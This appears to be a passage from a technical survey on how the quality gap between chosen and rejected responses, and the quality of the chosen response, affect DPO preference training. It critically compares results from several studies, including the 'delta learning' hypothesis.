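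Another option is to drop the rejected response when a pair is too close. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use DPO for pairs whose judge scores differ by at least 0.5 points and plain SFT on the chosen response for the rest, which came to 7,387 pairs in UltraFeedback. SFT has no rejected response in its loss, so it avoids lowering the chosen response's probability while pushing down a rejected one. They justify the switch by citing the link between similar responses and displacement. But Razin and colleagues established that link for responses with similar hidden states, while the 0.5-point threshold measures similarity in quality. Two responses with equal scores may have little else in common, and a pair that differs only by a digit that makes one answer wrong would still be trained with DPO because its scores would be far apart.

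There is less evidence that preventing displacement produces a better model. *ACPO* kept the chosen reward steady while the rejected reward changed more, which confirms that a loss can control how the probabilities change. But *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) cites a comparison by Li (2026) in which none of 20 DPO variants outperformed plain DPO after correcting for multiple comparisons. The paper's own experiments used a length-normalised form of DPO with an added SFT term. This term largely stopped the chosen responses from losing probability, but the model still lost ability on some tasks.

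## How results change as the quality gap widens

Four research groups directly tested whether models learn more from near misses in quality. Each group built training sets with different quality gaps, trained a copy of the same model on each set, and compared the results. All four found that the smallest gaps were not the best. The widest gaps did harm in two of the experiments and no clear harm in the other two.

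### Seven positions in the score distribution

The usual recipe for preference data pairs the best and worst of five scored samples. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) first shows that drawing many more samples can make the trained model worse, even though it should give a better chosen response and a wider gap. Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained this way had a length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 of 45.2% with 5 samples per prompt, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

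To see which pairings work, the researchers drew 200 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt and scored them with the reward model ArmoRM. For each prompt, they picked seven responses: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those closest to the mean score and to 1 and 2 standard deviations (SD) above and below it. These seven positions allow 21 pairings, and each pairing became a dataset. They used DPO to train four starting models on each dataset, producing 84 trained models. The starting models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct, and base versions of Llama and Mistral that had been through SFT only.

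Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 23.8% before preference training. Its score rose to 48.18% when the chosen response was 2 SD above the mean and the rejected response was 2 SD below it, but only to 34.63% when the rejected response was 1 SD above the mean. The wider pairing was the best in most cases across the four models. Even narrow pairs helped, and none of the 84 trained models ended up worse than it started.

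Repeating the experiment with 400 samples per prompt shows the pattern for Llama-3-8B-Instruct in more detail. The figures are length-controlled win rates, and the chosen response is the same throughout each column.

| Rejected response | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: 2 SD above mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 SD above mean | 28.4% | – |
| 1 SD above mean | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| Mean | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| 1 SD below mean | 48.3% | 48.4% |
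| 2 SD below mean | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| Lowest score | 42.0% | 39.4% |

The win rate climbs steeply as the rejected response's score falls to the mean, changes little over the next 2 SD, and then drops by 7 points in one column of the table and 11 in the other. When the chosen response is the highest-scoring one, any rejected response between the mean and 2 SD below it does about equally well. This is weaker support than Xiao and colleagues need for their claim that the position 2 SD below the mean is crucial. Differences of two or three points are hard to interpret, since doubling the number of samples was enough to raise the best pairing from 48.2% to 50.7%, but the final drop is too large to dismiss in this way.

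### Why the worst sample is a poor rejected response

Xiao and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting. If the scores of $n$ samples follow a normal distribution, the expected gap between the highest and the lowest is roughly

$$2 \cdot \text{SD} \cdot \sqrt{2 \ln n}$$

By this approximation, the gap grows from 3.6 SD with 5 samples to 6.9 SD with 400. They insert the gap into the $\log \sigma(\cdot)$ term of the DPO loss, which flattens when its argument is large, and conclude that as the gap widens, the learning signal fades and the model fits the peculiarities of extreme samples. They also tracked the training loss on six datasets that shared the same chosen responses. The loss fell furthest when the rejected response had the lowest score, and it hardly moved when the rejected response scored 2 SD above the mean.

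The derivation is flawed because the DPO loss uses implicit rewards, not the reward model's scores. Even if it used those scores, they would be far too small to reach the flat part of the curve, judging by Huang and Goyal's margins under the same reward model.

The loss curves are better evidence of overfitting, but they are equally consistent with the pairs being too easy. Loss on held-out pairs of the same kind would distinguish the two explanations, because it would be high if the model had overfitted and low if it had learned an easy but useless distinction.

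The second explanation is plausible because these responses are rare. The model writes a response as bad as the lowest-scoring of 400 samples only about once in 400 attempts, and it is perhaps a text that breaks off or repeats itself. Learning to avoid such texts may not change the model's ordinary answers much. A response 2 SD below the mean is more common, since about one in 44 normally distributed scores is that low or lower.

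The width of the gap may not be what causes the drop in win rate. If the scores are normally distributed, the highest and lowest of 400 samples lie about 3 SD from the mean. Pairing the highest with a response 2 SD below the mean then gives a gap of about 5 SD, and so does pairing a response 2 SD above the mean with the lowest. The first pairing reached a win rate of 49.1% and the second 39.4%, which would mean that the drop comes from using the lowest sample, not from the width of the gap. But the real scores may have a long lower tail, in which case the second gap was much wider than 5 SD. The result with 60 samples is some evidence of such a tail, because the win rate had already dropped to 43.0% even though the lowest of 60 normal scores is on average only 2.3 SD below the mean.

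For practical use, Xiao and colleagues propose taking the best of all $n$ samples as the chosen response and the worst of five random samples as the rejected one. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for a response 2 SD below the mean. If scores are normally distributed, the worst of five averages only 1.2 SD below the mean and falls to 2 SD or lower for about one prompt in nine. This difference should matter little because the results are so flat in that range.

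Under this rule, all four models improved as the number of samples rose from 5 to 200, except for a slight decline in Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200. With a second reward model, Skywork, the win rate rose and then levelled off. Scores on four academic benchmarks, including one on school mathematics, did not fall below those of the original model.

The size of the improvement depends on the baseline. Pairing the best of 400 samples with a sample two standard deviations below the mean gave 49.1%, nearly four points more than the study's run of the five-sample recipe. The study followed the set-up of Meng and colleagues, who had reported 48.2% for that recipe, three points higher than the study's run. Against their figure, the improvement is 0.9 points.

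### Gaps scored by a judge model

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *AIR* that training on pairs with wide quality gaps gave worse results than training on pairs with narrow ones. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that had already been through SFT. For each prompt, they took four responses from this model and four from other open models, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored each response individually from 0 to 9. They built training sets of similar size with gaps of 1 point, 2 or 3 points, and 4 points or more.

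Averaged over six benchmarks, training on moderate gaps scored 1.29 points higher than training on small gaps and 5.42 points higher than training on large ones. Small gaps therefore did about 4 points better than large ones, the reverse of what Xiao and colleagues found for most of their range. The difference between small and large gaps was greatest on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts on which GPT-4 judges the answers. Small gaps scored 0.2 points below moderate ones there, and large gaps scored 11.8 points below. Moderate gaps also gave the best results when Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct did the scoring.

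He and colleagues suggest that small gaps are noisy and that large ones make the task too simple. Another possible cause is that, when the gap was large, the trained model reduced its loss by learning to avoid the habits of one particular model. Responses from Phi-3-mini, one of the smaller models in their pool, averaged 3.59 points, while every other model averaged between 5.45 and 7.13. A rejected response at least 4 points worse than the chosen one cannot score above 5, so Phi-3-mini probably wrote a disproportionate share of the rejected responses in the large-gap pairs.

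Another of their tests shows how much a shortcut of this kind can lower scores. The average over three benchmarks was 29.4 when the source did not determine the label, 23.4 when the trained model had written every chosen response and other models every rejected one, and 15.9 when those sources were swapped. A shortcut based on the source cannot explain the drop that Xiao and colleagues saw, because all their responses came from the model they were training.

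He et al. also tested whether the absolute quality of the two responses matters when the gap between them stays the same. They grouped pairs by the score of the chosen response (8 or more, 7, and 6 or less) and kept the distribution of gaps similar across groups. Models trained on the high-scoring pairs beat those trained on the low-scoring pairs by 9.35 points on average and by 17.1 on Arena-Hard, more than any difference between gap sizes.

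The low-scoring group may be a special case, however, because many of its chosen responses were probably worse than what the Tülu model already wrote. The model's own responses averaged 6.69. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues had warned about such pairs. The result also doesn't show that training keeps improving as chosen responses get better. When He and colleagues later added their recommendations one at a time on 14,000 pairs, restricting the data to moderate gaps added 0.45 points and requiring high scores added another 1.36.

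### Gaps counted in satisfied constraints

Two groups used prompts with several explicit constraints, such as a maximum length, so that they could count how many each response satisfied rather than rely on overall scores.

In *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*, the researchers sampled responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used GPT-4o-mini to check them against one constraint at a time. When the chosen response broke a constraint, they reversed that constraint in the prompt, for example changing "fewer than 200 words" to "at least 200 words". The chosen response then satisfied every constraint in the new prompt. They defined the gap as the number of constraints on which the chosen and rejected responses differed, and trained on 5,000 pairs at each of three gap sizes: 1, 2, and 3 or more.

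| Measure | Gap of 1 | Gap of 2 | Gap of 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| SysBench: constraints satisfied | 80.9% | 82.9% | 83.2% |
| SysBench: replies satisfying every constraint | 67.7% | 70.3% | 69.9% |
| Multi-IF: accuracy in first turn | 75.1% | 75.5% | 76.5% |
| Multi-IF: accuracy in third turn | 59.4% | 59.8% | 61.3% |

SysBench tests whether a model keeps to its standing instructions through a five-turn conversation, and Multi-IF adds constraints over three turns. On SysBench, a gap of 2 does as well as a larger one. On Multi-IF, most of the improvement comes with the step to the widest group. The researchers conclude that larger gaps are consistently better, which is too strong for SysBench. They suggest that wider gaps help because the judge's occasional errors are less likely to reverse which response is ranked higher. The widest group combines all gaps of 3 or more, so it could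 hide a decline among the largest gaps.

In *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following*, Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored responses without a judge, using 23 constraints that a program can check, such as a fixed number of bold words or a one-sentence summary at the end. They generated 48,000 prompts with four, five or six of these constraints each and scored each response by the share of its prompt's constraints that it satisfied. They sampled 64 responses per prompt from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and paired them by the exact number of constraints satisfied, for example four against one. Within each comparison, they kept the number of pairs and the number of distinct prompts the same.

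IFEval is a benchmark of checkable instructions whose constraints differ from the 23 used in training. The original model scored 71.7% on it. Models trained with chosen responses that satisfied all four constraints scored 74.1% when the rejected responses satisfied three, 77.4% when they satisfied two and 79.2% when they satisfied one. When prompts had five constraints and the chosen responses satisfied all of them, the scores were 72.4%, 74.1% and 76.3% for gaps of one, two and three constraints.

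The second step is smaller than the first in one series and slightly larger in the other. On the paper's own harder test, which has four constraints in every prompt, the first series levelled off after the first step. Its trained models satisfied all four constraints in 33.4%, 37.7% and 37.5% of their responses.

Unlike He and colleagues, Kim and colleagues found that the level of the pair hardly mattered. On five-constraint prompts, training on pairs where the chosen response met four constraints and the rejected response met one led to 76.6% on IFEval, and pairs of five against two led to 76.3%. The rejected responses did help. In a separate comparison, SFT on the chosen responses alone reached 74.8%, while DPO on pairs with a mixture of gaps reached 78.7%.

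In another experiment, replacing some of the wide-gap pairs with narrower ones, with the training set size fixed, sometimes gave better results than using wide-gap pairs alone, but not reliably. If the effect is real, narrow-gap pairs contribute something that wide-gap pairs alone do not.

### Shared openings and harder prompts

The same study has evidence on similarity in wording. Kim and colleagues sampled whole responses independently and also used a tree search. In the search, the model writes part of a response and tries four continuations. It completes each continuation several times so that the program can score the results, then carries on from promising ones. Two continuations of the same partial text give a pair of responses with identical openings.

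Shared openings helped mainly when the quality gap was small. Averaged over the four comparisons at each gap size, they added 1.5 points on IFEval at a gap of one constraint, 0.3 points at two, and nothing at three. This fits the credit assignment problem, since a shared opening removes some of the differences unrelated to the label.

The evidence is only suggestive, because the tree search may also change what kind of response enters the data, and other details of the set-up shift the results by as much. For example, independently sampled pairs of four against three scored 76.7% in this comparison and 74.1% in the earlier one, perhaps because the training sets differed in size. Kim and colleagues consider the gain too small to ordinarily justify a tree search. Still, these scores show no sign that the shared openings did harm, which the work on likelihood displacement had made a possible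 concern.

Harder training prompts did not help. With independently sampled pairs and a gap of three constraints, models scored 79.7% on IFEval when trained on four-constraint prompts, 79.5% with five constraints and 77.8% with six. Training on six-constraint prompts gave the worst results even on test prompts with six constraints (12.3%, against 14.3% for training on four). Kim and colleagues argue that very difficult prompts overwhelm the model.

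However, the gap could explain part of the effect. A gap of three constraints is 75% of the score on a four-constraint prompt but 50% on a six-constraint prompt, so the pairs from harder prompts were closer in relative terms. With tree-search pairs at the same gap, models trained on each of the three sets scored between 14% and 15% on the six-constraint test.

### Comparing the four experiments

| Study | Model trained | Scorer | Chosen response as the gap widens | Effect of widening the gap |
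|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Four Llama and Mistral models, 7–8 billion parameters | ArmoRM, a reward model | Held at one position | Large rise, then flat, then a drop at the lowest-scoring sample |
| He and colleagues | Tülu 3 8B after SFT | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, 0 to 9 points | No control described | Up 1.3 points, then down 5.4 |
| *Reverse Preference Optimization* | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GPT-4o-mini, one constraint at a time | Always satisfies the rewritten prompt | Up, then flat on SysBench; up throughout on Multi-IF |
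| Kim and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | A program | Held at a fixed number of constraints | Up on IFEval; partly flat on harder tests |

The initial rise is the best-supported part of the pattern, although it was small in the experiment by He and colleagues. A plateau is also fairly common, and Geng and colleagues found one with pairs labelled by model size. Only two studies found a drop at wide gaps. The studies that count constraints may not have tested gaps wide enough to produce one. A difference of three constraints can't be converted into standard deviations of a reward model's scores, but a response that breaks three out of four formatting rules can still be coherent and on topic.

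The scorer probably affects where the curve flattens, because selecting the most extreme scores also selects the scorer's largest errors. If half of the variance in a reward model's scores is error, a response that scores 3 SD below the mean is, on average, only 1.5 SD below the mean in the part of the score that reflects quality. A measured gap of 6 SD is then a quality gap of only 3 SD on average. This would flatten the curve but not make it fall, because the lowest-scoring sample should still be worse than one that scores 2 SD below the mean. Scoring errors also can't explain all of the initial rise, because the rise also appears when a program checks the constraints.

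The choice of benchmark also matters. Both drops come from results that depend heavily on judge models comparing chat answers. AlpacaEval 2 is scored this way, and similar benchmarks largely determine the average used by He and colleagues. From their starting model to their final one, the Arena-Hard score rose by 25 points, but the score on a suite of coding, mathematics and reasoning tests rose by less than 3.

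The size of the drop varies even between two judged benchmarks. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments with 400 samples, pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, rather than with one 2 SD below the mean, lowered scores by 7 points on AlpacaEval 2 but by less than 3 on Arena-Hard. Testing very wide gaps on checkable tasks would show whether the drop is general or mostly due to judges' preferences.

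Xiao and colleagues and Kim and colleagues held the chosen response at a fixed level and made only the rejected one worse, and results still improved. Better chosen responses, which often come with a wider gap, therefore don't explain the rise in these two studies. With the usual recipe, drawing more samples improved the chosen responses, but the win rate fell. The drop in the experiment by He and colleagues is harder to interpret because their gap comparison balanced the number of pairs but, as far as they describe it, not the quality of the chosen responses.

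The studies also disagree about what happens when both responses improve together and the gap stays the same. Kim and colleagues found almost no benefit, while He and colleagues found a large one. In Xiao and colleagues' results, the better pair did worse. If the highest of 400 samples is about 3 SD above the mean, a gap of 1 SD at the very top of the range gave 28.4%, and the same gap one step lower gave 35.2%. Much of this disagreement may arise because He and colleagues' low-scoring pairs included chosen responses below the trained model's own average, while the chosen responses in these comparisons by Xiao and colleagues were all among the model's best samples.

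## Whether the gap or the quality of the better response drives learning

A wider quality gap usually comes with a better chosen response. Drawing more samples and keeping the best and the worst changes both, so either could explain an improvement. Two groups have reached nearly opposite conclusions about which matters. Pan and colleagues argue that the quality of the chosen response matters most, and that the gap matters little once it is large enough to give a signal. Geng and colleagues argue, in what they call the delta learning hypothesis, that the gap is enough as long as the chosen response is not much worse than what the trained model already writes. In their main experiments, both groups used DPO to train the SFT version of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, so neither the method nor the model explains the disagreement.

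### Better chosen responses at a constant gap

Pan and colleagues collected several responses to each UltraFeedback prompt and scored them with a Skywork reward model. They built four datasets that combine good or poor chosen responses with a wide or narrow gap. They made two more by swapping rejected responses between datasets, which changed the gap but not the chosen responses. The scores are mostly negative, but only the differences between them matter. Before preference training, the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 12.7%.

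| Dataset | Average chosen score | Average gap | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good chosen, wide gap | −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0% |
| The same chosen, narrower gap | −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6% |
| Poor chosen, wide gap | −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3% |
| Good chosen, narrow gap | −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4% |
| The same chosen, wider gap | −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2% |
| Poor chosen, narrow gap | −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3% |

Better chosen responses added 8.7 points when the gap was about 3.5 and 7.1 points when it was about 1.4. Widening the gap while keeping the chosen responses the same added only 1.4 points in one case and 0.8 in the other. The comparison is reasonably fair because the changes were of similar size. The chosen score rose by 2.2 and 3.0 reward points, and the gap widened by 1.6 and 3.2.

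The average score probably leaves out something that matters, though. The datasets that led to win rates of 28.4% and 31.6% have the same rejected responses, and their chosen responses differ by only 0.58 reward points on average. That is a very small difference to explain a rise of 3.2 percentage points in the win rate. The two sets of chosen responses may also differ in style or in which models wrote them.

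Training on poor chosen responses still raised the model's chat win rate, as scored by the judge, well above 12.7%, but it slightly lowered the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions. The model scored 74.3% on IFEval before training, and 73.8% and 72.3% after training on the two sets with poor chosen responses.

### Worse rejected responses with the chosen one fixed

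In a second experiment, Pan and colleagues sorted five responses per prompt into tiers, from best to worst, and trained on seven combinations of tiers. These are the UltraFeedback results, with each gap calculated from the average reward scores of the two tiers.

| Chosen | Rejected | Gap | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | High | 2.29 | 33.6% |
| Best | Medium | 3.25 | 34.2% |
| Best | Low | 3.97 | 34.5% |
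| Best | Worst | 7.61 | 36.5% |
| High | Worst | 5.32 | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | 4.36 | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | 3.64 | 25.8% |

Improving the chosen response from low to best added 10.7 points when the rejected response was kept at worst, while worsening the rejected response from high to worst added 2.9 points when the chosen response was kept at best.

Pan and colleagues conclude that worsening the rejected response has no consistent effect. This holds on Open Assistant 2, a smaller collection of prompts on which they repeated the experiment, where the win rates for the same four steps were 19.6%, 19.3%, 19.2% and 20.9%. On UltraFeedback, however, the win rate rose at every step, and so did the scores on IFEval and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The win rate rose almost in proportion to the gap, by 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points for each extra reward point. Although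 each figure averages three training runs, the rise at any single step is small enough to be chance, but the total rise is less likely to be chance.

The 10.7 points overstate the effect of the chosen response, because the gap doubled over the same runs. Comparing best-over-low with low-over-worst gives a better estimate, because their gaps are nearly equal (3.97 and 3.64). The chosen responses in best-over-low score 3.97 reward points higher, and the win rate is 8.7 points higher. Raising both responses by one reward point therefore added about 2.2 points to the win rate, while lowering the rejected response by one added about 0.5. On this benchmark, the chosen response matters about four times as much, but the gap also has an effect.

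### When DPO turns into imitation

Pan and colleagues also describe a setting in which the rejected responses drop out of the calculation almost entirely. Suppose the chosen responses are fixed, and the developers draw each rejected response afresh from the model as it trains. Early in training every pair has a weight of about one half, so the average push away from the rejected responses is proportional to

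$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The probabilities always add up to 1, so the pushes against the model's own samples cancel on average. This leaves the push towards the chosen responses, which is SFT, and a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The approximation holds when $\beta$ is small.

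Their test results are consistent with this. On UltraFeedback, SFT on the best responses reached a win rate of 35.8%, and DPO with freshly sampled rejected responses reached 37.6%. On Open Assistant 2, SFT reached 18.7% and DPO reached 19.0%.

Comparing the same SFT run with ordinary DPO gives a result less favourable to their general conclusion. DPO on the same chosen responses, with the worst responses as the rejected ones, scored higher on the other tests.

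| UltraFeedback prompts | Before training | SFT on best responses | DPO, best over worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.7% | 35.8% | 36.5% |
| IFEval | 74.3% | 74.1% | 77.4% |
| MMLU | 62.1% | 61.6% | 64.8% |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8% | 57.1% | 62.2% |

Imitation alone improved AlpacaEval 2 scores nearly as much as DPO did. It did not improve scores on IFEval or MMLU, where DPO's whole improvement came from having a rejected response to compare with. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, falls in between. So the claim that the chosen response matters most depends heavily on AlpacaEval 2, the benchmark on which imitation works best.

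Another of their experiments points to a factor other than the gap or the quality of the chosen response. They replaced a tenth of the pairs in the best-over-low data. For each of those prompts, the model being trained wrote eight responses, and the best was compared with the original chosen response. Whichever the reward model scored higher became the chosen response, and the other replaced the original rejected response. These new pairs were probably closer in quality than the ones they replaced, yet the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%. The same change to a dataset with poorer chosen responses raised the win rate only from 25.8% to 27.7%.

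### The delta learning hypothesis

Geng and colleagues define delta learning as the case where the chosen response is no better than what the model can already write, so SFT on it does not help, but preference training on the pair still takes the model beyond the chosen response. Their experiment with bold headings meets both conditions. Preference training raised the average number of headings from 5.9 to 81.1. When they reversed the labels, the average fell from 5.9 to 1.1, so the direction of the difference matters.

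General quality is harder to measure than the number of headings. In their first test of it, Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model rated close to or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena. They then trained this Llama model on the remaining responses. SFT on the chosen responses lowered its average over eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 54.0, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 59.0. The average for the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 fell from 63.9 to 56.1 with SFT and rose to 64.5 with DPO.

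In a second test, no chosen response could be better than the model's own, because the model being trained, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote them all. A related 3-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones. DPO raised the average score from 63.9 to 64.3. DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2, and SFT on the model's own responses lowered it to 62.7. The improvement of 0.4 would be weak evidence by itself, but reversing the labels at least moved the score in the opposite direction.

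The main test kept the Tülu 3 prompts but replaced the expensive responses and labels with pairs of responses from small models, treating the larger model's response as the chosen one. GPT-4o rated the chosen responses from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.44 for those in the original data.

| Preference data for Tülu 3 8B | Average of 11 benchmarks | AlpacaEval 2 |
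|---|---|---|
| None (after SFT only) | 57.2 | 12.2% |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 15.8% |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 24.9% |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 | 32.8% |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 36.1% |

The weak pairs matched the original data. They also raised the average of another model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for its own original preference data. Even pairs from the two smallest Qwen models helped Tülu, although the 1.5-billion-parameter model that wrote the chosen responses averages 45.8 on these benchmarks, over 11 points below Tülu.

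Safety was an exception. On three benchmarks of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to trick a model into answering harmful requests), the average fell from 90.1 to 74.7 after training on pairs with Qwen 3B responses chosen over Qwen 1.5B responses. The original Tülu data also lowered it, to 79.1. Geng and colleagues point out that Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B, scoring 57.6 compared with 71.1. If that is the cause, the gap between chosen and rejected responses was positive in overall quality but negative in jailbreak resistance, and the model learned from both.

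### Twenty-one model pairings

Geng and colleagues tested how large the gap has to be by pairing seven Qwen 2.5 models, which range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In each of the 21 possible pairs, the larger model wrote the chosen responses. GPT-4o scored 10,000 responses from each model on a scale from 1 to 5, and the gap was the difference between the two models' average scores.

The benchmark average rose until the gap reached about 0.55 points, then stayed level. It showed no sign of the drop that Xiao and colleagues found at the widest gaps. The original Tülu 3 data fell on the same curve, although its developers made it in a completely different way.

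Three pairings did not fit the curve. The 1.5B over 0.5B pairs helped less than their gap predicted, probably because their chosen responses were so much worse than Tülu's own. The 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B pairs made Tülu worse. During training on these last two sets of pairs, the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected responses fell. Geng and colleagues suggest that this is especially harmful when both responses are much better than what the model writes, because the model is then learning to avoid good behaviour. Another possibility is that when two models are so close in ability, the smaller one often writes the better response, which makes a label based on size wrong. But that would apply to the 32B over 14B pairs too, and they did not make Tülu worse.

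They also tested how much the quality of the chosen response matters. They grouped the 21 datasets by the model that wrote the chosen responses, took the best DPO result in each group, and compared it with SFT on the same model's responses. SFT helped only when the responses came from a model stronger than Tülu, and stronger models helped more. DPO helped in every group. Its results improved as the model writing the chosen responses got stronger, but hardly at all once that model was about as good as Tülu. DPO with chosen responses from the 3-billion-parameter model beat SFT on responses from the 72-billion-parameter one. Taking the best result in each group should have favoured the largest models, because the 72-billion-parameter model had six possible partners and the 1.5-billion-parameter model had one, so the levelling-off is more convincing. The comparison with SFT is less convincing,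 because Tülu had already gone through SFT on strong responses and had less to gain from more of it.

### Why two weak teachers can improve a stronger student

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model that sorts inputs into two classes using one list of weights, $\theta$. Let $\theta^*$ be the weights that classify every input correctly. In their set-up, a model's accuracy depends only on $\alpha$, the cosine of the angle between its weights and $\theta^*$:

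$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\arccos \alpha}{\pi}$$

Two teachers label each input, and the student learns to prefer the better teacher's label to the worse teacher's. Where the teachers agree, the two halves of the update cancel. Averaged over all inputs, the student moves in the direction

$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\lVert \theta_c \rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert \theta_r \rVert}$$

with $\theta_c$ the better teacher's weights and $\theta_r$ the worse teacher's. The part of $v$ that points towards $\theta^*$ has length $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$. It is positive whenever one teacher is better than the other, however bad they both are.

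The rest of $v$ comes from the teachers' errors, and it could make the student's own errors worse. Let $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ be the parts of the student's and the teachers' weights, each scaled to length 1, that are perpendicular to $\theta^*$. The student improves at first if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0 \, \langle e_0,\; e_c - e_r \rangle$$

In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, so the right-hand side is usually close to zero. Geng and colleagues give the example of a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs improve the student. The left-hand side in this example is 0.096. The right-hand side has a typical size of about 0.013 in 2,000 dimensions, but 0.2 in 10 dimensions, where it would often exceed the left-hand side.

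The theorem guarantees an improvement but not a large one. If all three models' errors are perpendicular to one another, the student can reach at most 80.2% accuracy by moving along $v$. If it keeps going, its accuracy falls to 57%, worse than either teacher's. Errors that the teachers share cancel in $v$, so if both teachers' errors lie in the same direction and the accuracies are unchanged, the student can reach 87%. This calculation goes beyond what Geng and colleagues claim, and it is for logistic regression rather than a language model. But it suggests why two models from one family might make useful pairs, and why similarity between chosen and rejected responses could help a model learn from a given gap.

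### Gaps in mathematical reasoning

Lee and colleagues tested delta learning on Nemotron-8B, a model trained to reason step by step. They first compared two sets of preference pairs for the same kind of mathematics problem. In one set, DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, wrote both responses, and the chosen one was correct and the rejected one incorrect. In the other, two small models wrote the responses, s1-7B the chosen one and s1-3B the rejected one, and nobody checked the answers. DPO on either set improved Nemotron by a similar amount. SFT on the DeepSeek-R1 solutions also helped, but SFT on the s1-7B solutions made Nemotron worse. Geng and colleagues found the same pattern.

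Lee and colleagues next kept s1-3B as the source of rejected responses and used increasingly strong models for the chosen ones. Scores in mathematics barely changed, but scores in science and coding, which the training problems did not cover, rose steadily. The gap between the judge's scores for chosen and rejected responses also widened. For step coherence (how well each step of a solution follows from the one before), it grew from 0.96 points to 2.08. Lee and colleagues credit the wider gap for the improvement. But the chosen responses also got better, and they did not test widening the gap by worsening only the rejected responses, so the result supports Pan and colleagues' explanation equally well.

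Those comparisons concern the generator-level gap, while the rest of the paper looks at the sample-level gap within each pair. That gap may come from the chosen solution reaching the right answer when the rejected one does not. To test this, Lee and colleagues had Nemotron-4B write solutions to 3,500 problems and built pairs in all four combinations of correct or incorrect chosen and rejected solutions.

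In mathematics, the model scored about 71.1% before DPO and between 71.9% and 73.0% after. Pairs with a correct chosen solution and an incorrect rejected one worked best, and pairs with two incorrect solutions worked worst, but even pairs that preferred an incorrect solution to a correct one raised the score. On the science tests, the model scored 57.3% and 57.1% after training on the two sets with incorrect rejected solutions, and 56.7% and 56.6% after training on the two with correct rejected solutions.

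Lee and colleagues infer that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning and not in the final answer. But incorrect solutions are probably less coherent than correct ones on average, so the reversed pairs should mostly teach worse reasoning as well as wrong answers. Training on them still helped, which suggests that DPO on any of these pairs has some general benefit, perhaps by changing the format or length of the solutions. If so, the improvement due to the gap is closer to the 1.1 points between the best and worst combinations than to the full rise of 1.9.

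In their last experiment, they started from 16,500 pairs in which s1-32B's response was chosen over s1-3B's, and kept only those with the largest gaps on one of the judge's five qualities. On hard mathematics problems, the model trained on all the pairs scored 60%, and models trained on the top 5,000 scored within 0.65 points of that, whichever quality was used to select them. Training on the top 1,000 raised the score by up to 2.3 points over the untrained model. Selecting by step coherence worked most consistently.

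This is good evidence that most of the pairs were unnecessary, but weaker evidence that the selected pairs were better for training than the others. The results were compared only with those from the full set and the untrained model, and 5,000 pairs drawn at random might have done about as well. Selecting for large gaps also tends to select good chosen responses, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the gap from the effect of the chosen response's quality.

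### Pairing strong and weak models in practice

The developers of Olmo 3 adopted delta learning on a large scale. They paired responses from a 32-billion-parameter model with responses from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. They also made pairs labelled by a GPT judge, and deliberately lowered the quality of the rejected responses in them. *Olmo 3* reports that the resulting pairs did much better than the preference data for OLMo 2, and describes high contrast between the two responses as critical. The two kinds of pairs improved performance on different tasks, so the developers combined them.

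The chosen and rejected responses in these data differ in length as well as quality. In about a fifth of the pairs, the chosen response is more than 500 tokens longer than the rejected one. A model could lower its loss on such pairs just by writing more.

Curci and colleagues found that training on responses from a single pair of models can fail. They started with the preference data for OLMo 2 1B, which contained responses from several models, ranked by a judge. They then had a single pair of models write new responses to the same prompts, and trained six models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on each version. The original data improved all six on average. When Qwen3-4B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones, three of the models got worse, and the other three either didn't change or ended up far behind the same models trained on the original data.

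Other pairings, including one with Qwen3-32B responses chosen over Qwen3-0.6B responses, did only a little better. OLMo 2 1B averaged 38.8% over four benchmarks after SFT. Training on the original data raised that average by 4.8 points, while training on the new pairs lowered it by a mean of 0.1 points across the pairings.

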